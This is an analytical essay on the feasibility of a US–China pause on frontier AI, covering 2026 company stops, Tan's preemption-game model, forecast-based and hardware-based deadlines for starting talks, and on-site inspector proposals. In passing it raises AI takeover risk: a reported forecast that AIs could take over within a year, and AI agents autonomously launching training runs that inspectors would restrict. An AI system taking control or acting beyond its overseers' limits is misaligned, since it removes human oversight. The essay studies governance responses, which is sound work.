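### Why company stops are weak evidence about a global pause

These events show that stopping one developer can take only a few days. OpenAI took at most five days in September, and the Commerce Department already had the legal power it used in June. The events also support the view that incidents make stopping easier. No leading company stopped when the open letter asked them to in March 2023, but the two leading companies both stopped in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong.

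But the 2026 stops were all by American companies, and each company chose what to stop and when to restart without having to convince a rival that the stop was real. A global pause would require both governments to agree on the scope, let inspectors in and keep to the deal for years, and the 2026 stops didn't test whether they would.

A company that stops development also loses some of its lead over competitors that continue. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because only a few months usually separate the American developers, and their lead over Chinese ones seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of a lead of that length, so a company could delay a few times and stay ahead of Chinese developers, but it could not pause for several years and do so.

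Developers also lose more progress during a delay than they used to. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a developer that stopped for six weeks would lose as much progress as it would have lost in 12 weeks in 2025. This acceleration makes a pause harder for developers to accept, but it also gives everyone else a stronger reason to want one.

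### Revenue and investment

The money at stake grew very fast in 2026. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $6 billion a year in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* reported that it was over $40 billion by August 2026. Tom's Hardware put planned 2026 investment by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at $725 billion, 77% more than the year before. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November.

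Financial pressure does not seem to make every delay harder. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day it announced a delay, although they had traded below their $83 issue price the week before. One day's trading can't show why, and investors may have liked the prospect of rules that the largest companies can most easily follow. But the rise suggests that shareholders will tolerate a delay of six weeks.

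AI companies and their lenders would probably be much less tolerant of a pause without an end date. Customers could keep paying for existing models, so much of today's revenue would survive. But companies are not planning $725 billion of investment just to run those models, so they and their lenders would have strong reasons to lobby for an early end.

Company leaders also find it easier to express support than to act on it. After Amodei's September essay, Altman agreed that companies should pace the frontier and promised to accept outside evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither fully endorsed his plan, and that the companies continued to invest heavily in more capable systems. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went somewhat further and proposed evolving limits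 on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Such a limit could become a trigger for a pause if governments adopted it.

### Jobs and public opinion

Job losses have so far been too limited to show whether they would create the will for a pause, since they have given young programmers a grievance but not the general public. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but their study's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

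American polls since 2023 have mostly found more support than opposition for slowing or pausing AI, so a pause would not be unpopular at first. But respondents give up nothing by saying yes, so the polls don't show how many would still support a pause after a year of falling share prices, or if they believed that China was cheating.

Public alarm could also come too late for a global pause. By the time AI is visibly replacing workers and acting competently on its own, a developer may already be training a system capable of taking control. A president could still order domestic companies to stop, but there might not be enough time to negotiate a treaty.

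### What governments did

The incidents changed what governments discussed more than what they were willing to limit. In September, Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. It is voluntary, and none of those measures limits what a company may train.

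In December the administration still opposes a slowdown, though Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions as Democrats prepare to take over Congress. Congress could pass laws that bind American companies, but only the president can negotiate a pause with China.

Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about AI. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should have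 no illusions about their differences. The incident channel was still not operating in mid-November, and neither side has proposed discussing a limit on training.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. These meetings make it easier for either leader to propose a pause if he comes to want one. Shared testing methods would also help, because a pause triggered by AI capabilities needs tests whose results both sides accept.

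China's response to Amodei shows how hard it would still be to reach agreement. According to Alberto, Beijing dismissed his essay as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". China would have to accept limits while the United States continued to deny it the best chips. Any global pause that froze countries' current ranking in AI would raise the same objection.

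Muhammad Amir argues in his Australian Institute of International Affairs article that rivalry makes a pause unworkable, because Washington would not accept a freeze it couldn't verify and Beijing would not accept one while American companies were ahead. He thinks states can agree more easily on rules that benefit them whatever their rival does, such as keeping humans in charge of lethal force and having a direct line for emergencies. The agreements Trump and Xi reached in 2026 fit that description closely.

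His claim that nobody can inspect AI the way they inspect a reactor is weaker, because satellites can still see sites large enough for a dangerous training run. Better training methods will make verification harder, though, even if political will grows.

Amodei also argues that a pause is infeasible because authoritarian states could get ahead. thezvi notes that this objection seems to apply to an American pause that China doesn't join, and wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party took part. The answer would show whether Amodei opposes a global pause in principle or only doubts that governments can arrange one.

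### Tan's model of the race

It might seem that states would slow down once they believed AGI could ruin them all. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains why they might not. He is a finance researcher at Macquarie University in Australia, and he treats the race as a preemption game, in which each player fears that the other will move first. Two states can each deploy AGI. If one of them does, the payoffs are

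Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of AGI and π is the probability that it is safe. D is each state's loss if it isn't safe, I is the cost of building it, and S is the follower's share of the prize. Tan expects S to be close to zero, because the winner would dominate the follower economically and militarily.

The term for shared ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. A state therefore prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

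Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AGI is worth 20 to the leader and nothing to the follower, costs 1 to build and has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, each state loses 100. The leader's expected payoff is 16 − 20 − 1 = −5 and the follower's is −20, so each state would rather lead even though it expects a loss. If ruin meant a loss of 1,000 instead, the payoffs would be −185 and −200, and leading would still be better by 15. Tan calls the conditions under which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

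Tan contrasts the race to AGI with nuclear deterrence. A state that doesn't launch a nuclear strike usually survives, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to hold back. In the race Tan describes, a rival's AGI can still ruin a state that holds back.

A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If the rival's AGI had only a 70% chance of being safe, the follower's payoff in the example would fall to −30, and the advantage of leading would grow from 15 to 25. In that case D affects the decision, and a higher D pushes the state to move faster. This resembles the argument that careful American companies must stay ahead of China.

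Tan concludes that a warning shot would not end the race by itself. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Suicide Region* (2025), he argues that an accident might raise both states' estimates of D without changing their choice. An accident would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable.

The reaction to the Hugging Face attack is roughly what Tan would predict. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for incidents but did not slow down. OpenAI did pause, and Tan's model may explain that too, because the attack damaged OpenAI's reputation far more than its competitors', and harm to one company doesn't cancel out the way shared ruin does. This is only a loose test, since the model is about deploying AGI and the 2026 incidents involved much weaker systems.

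The model also assumes that the rival will go ahead anyway. In the example, if neither state deployed AGI, neither would lose anything, which is better than −5 or −20. By Tan's account, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) studied the choice before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan thinks the race has already started, so each state assumes its rival will keep advancing. The two results suggest that fear of ruin can help governments keep a pause if each side believes the other has stopped, but does little to stop a race when neither believes this.

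### What would change the incentives

Tan thinks voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. One of his remedies is a large deposit that a developer would lose if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to apply before any catastrophe, because afterwards there might be nobody left to collect it. In the example, a deposit above 75 would make following better than leading. Tan's general rule is a deposit of twice D, since a launch puts both states at risk.

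He admits that nobody could post such a sum for a risk to the whole world, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some launches. Deposits suit companies better than states, because a government can seize a company's deposit but no higher authority could make the United States or China pay.

Another remedy is to guarantee the follower a share of AGI's value. In the example, neither state would gain by going first if the follower were sure of more than about 47%. A treaty could promise this share, but the winner would have to keep the promise after AGI had made it strong enough to break it. Sharing access to models during a pause, as Plan A proposes, may be more believable because each side can see whether the other is doing it.

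Inspections would also help, but how much depends on when they begin. If they begin while both sides are far from AGI, they give each side a reason to wait. A leading state that confirms its rival is years away has no need to hurry and can hold off until deployment looks safe. If inspections begin when AGI is close, they could set off a race to finish, because a state that learns its rival is about to win may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing.

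## Forecast dates compared with hardware and cost as guides to timing

Inspections help most if they begin while AGI is still years away, so governments need some idea of how long they have. Many people rely on forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Others doubt anyone can forecast this, and instead ask how much computing power AGI would take and how much of it a violator could hide.

The argument from forecasts is a subtraction:

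latest date to start talks = date dangerous AI arrives − lead time

The arrival date should be the one forecasters expect if nobody slows development, because that is what the talks are meant to prevent.

### What the forecasters are predicting

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the shortest forecasts. The forecasters, who work with the AI Futures Project, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They use the term for the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. The middle of that range is 50%, so their median is roughly January 2028.

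In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker system has to pass a conversation test, do well on a few exams and play an old video game. The stronger one also has to assemble a complicated model car with a robot, so robotics probably accounts for part of the four-year gap.

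The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, expected it in 2047. To count as AGI in the survey, a system had to outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

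Both that definition and the one for top-expert-dominating AI are demanding, so definitions explain little of the 20-year gap between the two groups. The panel answered months before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### How long agreements have taken

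American, British and Soviet negotiators began talks on a nuclear test ban in October 1958. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came into force in October 1963, almost five years later. For much of that time the three countries disagreed about inspections on each other's territory. They reached agreement within two weeks in July 1963, after leaving out underground tests, which were hard to detect from abroad, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

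The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in March 1970, about four and a half years after the United States presented a draft in August 1965. Members without nuclear weapons then had to negotiate their own inspection arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. China and France, which already had nuclear weapons, didn't join until 1992.

The nuclear deal with Iran was quicker. Serious talks began in September 2013, an interim freeze on parts of Iran's programme was in force within four months, and the final deal took effect in January 2016, after 28 months. The presence of International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors at Iran's declared nuclear sites helped, and no such agency exists for AI.

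Kokotajlo thinks a deal on AI would look more like the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War than like a treaty. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, planning together without fully trusting each other. The wartime cooperation began within months. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and by October the Soviets had a supply agreement with Washington and London. But the allies were sending each other equipment, which is much easier to agree on than letting a rival inspect laboratories.

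The table subtracts the interim freeze's four months, the Iran deal's 28 months, and the older treaties' roughly five years from each forecast date. It treats the expert panel's date as mid-2050.

| Forecast | Arrival | Start talks by, with a 4-month lead | With 28 months | With 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, top-expert-dominating AI | January 2028 | September 2027 | September 2025 | January 2023 |
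| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2028 | April 2028 | April 2026 | August 2023 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | June 2032 | June 2030 | October 2027 |
| Expert panel, AGI | 2050 | early 2050 | early 2048 | mid-2045 |

With the Iran deal's lead time, the deadlines run from September 2025 to early 2048, a range of more than 22 years. For any one forecast, changing the lead time moves the deadline by less than five years, so the deadline depends far more on the forecast.

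All these arrival dates are medians, so a government that met its deadline exactly would still have about an even chance of being too late. One that wanted better odds would have to start earlier, and how much earlier depends on how uncertain the forecast is. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Halstead put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, a rise of only 20 percentage points in five years.

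### How far the forecasts move

A deadline is hard to plan around if the forecast behind it keeps moving. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), improvements to the group's model made its median date for fully automated coding three to five years later, mostly because of a better account of how AI speeds up AI research. By April 2026, new evidence had moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. With a lead time of 28 months, that change moved his deadline for starting talks from early 2028 to early 2025.

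The main reason for the November change was METR's report. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. They suspect the model was wrong, though it's also possible that something unlikely happened.

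Outsiders can't check much of the evidence for that change. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence from their report, saying it was proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR puts the speed-up from all causes at 1.3 to 3 times.

According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, predicts that AIs could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If Christiano is right, only a pause put in place as quickly as the Iran freeze would come in time. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or fails when AI takes longer.

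In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the short forecasts rest on the wrong data. He says that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and he cites figures on internal use at OpenAI and Google in which AI completes much shorter tasks than the forecasts assume. By his reading, the length of research task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. His data are closer to real work than a benchmark is, but he has little from Anthropic, whose progress prompted the November change, so he and the forecasters are partly describing different companies.

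### Inspectors inside the companies

The lead time may be shorter than the treaties suggest if governments can do without new technology. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that a verified slowdown would not have to wait for years of research on devices that check what chips are doing without revealing secrets. Many sceptics think it would. Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, propose sending human inspectors from each country into the other's leading AI companies.

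The inspectors would have physical access to laboratories and data centres. They could read, but not change, the companies' internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Choussat and Khoja point out that companies already keep most of these records, and that inspectors could use AI to search them. To prevent an intelligence explosion, inspectors would first check whether the jobs using the most computing were capability research. Inspectors could also limit how long AI agents work on their own, and stop AIs from starting training runs.

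Governments would look for hidden projects using the chip records, satellite images and electricity data that other proposals rely on. Choussat and Khoja think this could support many years of delay, during which the two countries could develop better verification methods.

Their proposal would eliminate the lead time for device research but not for diplomacy. They point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. START, the treaty that allowed many of those visits, took nine years to negotiate. The proposal also does more to police known companies than hidden sites, where a long pause is weakest.

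Inspections could also expose trade secrets. In a full pause, a state with a hidden site could use whatever its inspectors learned abroad, and AGI would become cheap enough to hide sooner. Choussat and Khoja say that inspection would reveal little more than spies already learn, because AI companies are so easy to steal from, which may be true of a slowdown in which both sides keep advancing.

METR's visit to Anthropic is the nearest thing to a trial of on-site inspection. The researchers needed no treaty or new device to get in, and Mother Jones reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access. Zvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since agreed to allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. But the redactions showed that METR depends on the company's cooperation. A Chinese inspector would need a legal right to stay after the company objected, and permission to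 tell Beijing everything. Checking for a forbidden training run should at least be easier than measuring how much AI speeds up research.

The lead time might fall below a year if the talks moved as fast as those for the interim freeze with Iran and inspectors needed only a few months to get established, which is close to the best case. With a lead time of one year, talks would still have to start in January 2027 under the AI Futures Project's forecast.

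### The computing behind the forecasts

The argument from hardware and cost doesn't need a date for AGI's arrival. A pause stays enforceable until AGI requires no more computing power than inspectors might miss at a single site, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The argument therefore depends on how much computing power AGI requires, which nobody knows.

Forecasters often need the same number. Suppose that a leading developer can use F chips for a year-long training run today, that its supply of chips grows by a factor of c each year, and that better methods cut the number needed by a factor of m each year. If AGI arrives after T years, when the developer has as many chips as it needs, then the number needed with today's methods is

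N = F × (c × m)^T

With made-up values of 100,000 chips, c = 2 and m = 3, AGI in 18 months implies that N is 100,000 × 6^1.5, or about 1.5 million chips. As long as computing is what holds AGI back, a forecast date can be converted into an amount of computing, and vice versa.

The AI Futures Project's model similarly estimates the "effective compute" that an automated coder requires, which counts better methods as extra computing, and then projects when a company will have that much. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates this requirement in three ways: from the length of task that AI can complete, from AI companies' revenue, and from how much AI speeds up programmers. All three gave basically the same date, which struck Kokotajlo and made him somewhat more confident. However, the model converts all three estimates into dates using the same projected growth in computing, so their agreement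 is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasts would be.

A simpler version of the calculation leaves out computing. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI doubles programmers' speed, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, until about May 2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the date would be November 2027. But these gains came while computing was growing very fast, so the trend might not continue if chip supplies stopped growing.

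Naam's objection doesn't depend on computing, and the expert panel's members didn't have to say how much computing they thought AGI would take. Still, people who distrust the AI Futures Project's dates can't get a more reliable deadline just by basing it on hardware instead. They would need their own estimate of N, which would usually imply a date.

Unlike an arrival date alone, the hardware argument can show whether a pause would hold, because it includes the point at which the pause would break down. Inspectors could test that point by trying to find sites of different sizes.

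### AGI in 2028 and AGI in 2045

The forecast deadline is based on when a leading developer would build AGI openly, while the hardware deadline is based on when a hidden site could train it.

Suppose AGI would arrive in mid-2028, which implies that training it with today's methods would take 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The number needed falls by a factor of three each year, while a hidden 10-megawatt site gains about a third more computing each year, so such a site could train AGI from mid-2030. Leading developers would get there two years earlier because they have far more chips. The deadline based on the forecast therefore comes before the one based on hidden sites, and if a pause needed the same lead time as the Iran deal, the forecast deadline passed in early 2026.

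Even if governments began a pause before that deadline, hardware would limit how long it held. A pause that kept new chips out of hidden sites but did not slow the development of better methods would hold for about 4.5 years if it began today and about 2.6 years if it began just before AGI arrived.

One possible meaning of a mid-2045 forecast is that progress is slow, with chips and methods together improving only twofold a year and each contributing equally. The formula then gives about 37 billion H100-equivalents with today's methods, some 1,800 times the number of frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted. A hidden site could not train AGI until about 2050, so the forecast deadline again comes first, and talks could wait until early 2043.

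AGI might instead be late because nobody has found the right method. Suppose the method takes 10^27 FLOP. A hidden site could perform about a third of that in a year today and, as chips improve, all of it in a year from late 2030. If the method were found in 2045, hidden sites would have had enough computing power for about 15 years, and a pause that began then would be unenforceable from the start.

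| Case | Talks must start by, from the forecast | A hidden site could train AGI | Talks must start by, from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in mid-2028 | early 2026 | mid-2030 | early 2028 |
| AGI in mid-2045, with slow progress | early 2043 | 2050 | 2048 |
| AGI in mid-2045, after a missing method | early 2043 | late 2030 | mid-2028 |

The last hardware deadline is probably too strict. Chips wear out, so a register of every chip made from 2037 onwards might cover nearly all those still working in 2045, and talks could then wait until about 2035. But forecasters can't predict a breakthrough by extending a trend, and one could come in 2033 as easily as in 2045. Anyone who thinks AGI depends on a new idea therefore has more reason to register chips early than someone who thinks it depends on bigger data centres.

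### Whether a pause is always too weak or too early

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has proposed a slowdown in which companies must spend a fixed share of their computing on safety work that is either done by outside organisations or published in full. In the discussion of this proposal, one participant argued that a global pause is a mistake whether AGI is close or far. If AGI is very close, they argued, enforcement problems would keep a pause from slowing progress enough to allow long-term plans. If it isn't, they thought governments should wait because the case for a pause will be stronger later.

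Another participant replied that if AGI is very close, it probably takes a lot of computing power, and governments can plausibly regulate large concentrations of chips. The 2028 case supports this, since hidden sites are two years behind the open ones. Lead time is the greater difficulty, because talks that began now and took 28 months would end in April 2029, after AGI had arrived.

A slowdown like Hubinger's could help with that. A participant suggested limiting capability research to 15% of each American company's computing, down from roughly half now, and guessed that this might roughly halve the speed of progress. The remaining 18 months would then become three years, and the talks would finish about eight months before AGI arrived. This is optimistic, because the limit would weaken as companies bought more chips and would not bind Chinese developers. But it means there are options between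 a full global pause now and no pause.

The argument for waiting is right about one of the 2045 cases, the one in which progress is slow. A pause that began today would then hold for more than 40 years, and one that began in 2036 would hold for about 25, so waiting would leave plenty of time. If AGI instead depends on a method that no one has found yet, a late pause might be impossible to enforce unless governments had registered the chips beforehand.

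The participant who posed the dilemma would have accepted a strong pause now, and mainly feared a weak one, which might drive AI research into secret American and Chinese programmes, hold back safety research more than capability research, and make a strong pause harder to get later. The reply was that a ban has probably reduced human cloning, even though somebody could do it in secret. Cloning is a poor comparison, since no government expects it to decide a war. The participant also wanted governments to build chip controls and monitoring in the meantime, so the advice to wait applied only to the halt.

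The same participant offered a test that depends on the arrival date. Suppose that, at today's speeds, dangerous AI is x years away and researchers need y years to learn how to make it safe. A policy that multiplies the speed of capability research by c and the speed of safety research by s succeeds if x/c is greater than y/s. If AGI is 18 months away and the safety work would take ten years, s must be at least 6.7 times c.

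If secret projects kept capability advancing at 5% of today's pace, safety research would need to continue at only a third of its current pace. If they kept it advancing at 20%, safety research would have to go a third faster than it does now. The participant doubted that a moratorium could meet this requirement, because violators would prioritize capability. Whether it could depends on how well inspectors limit hidden projects and how much safety work remains, and a forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't include either.
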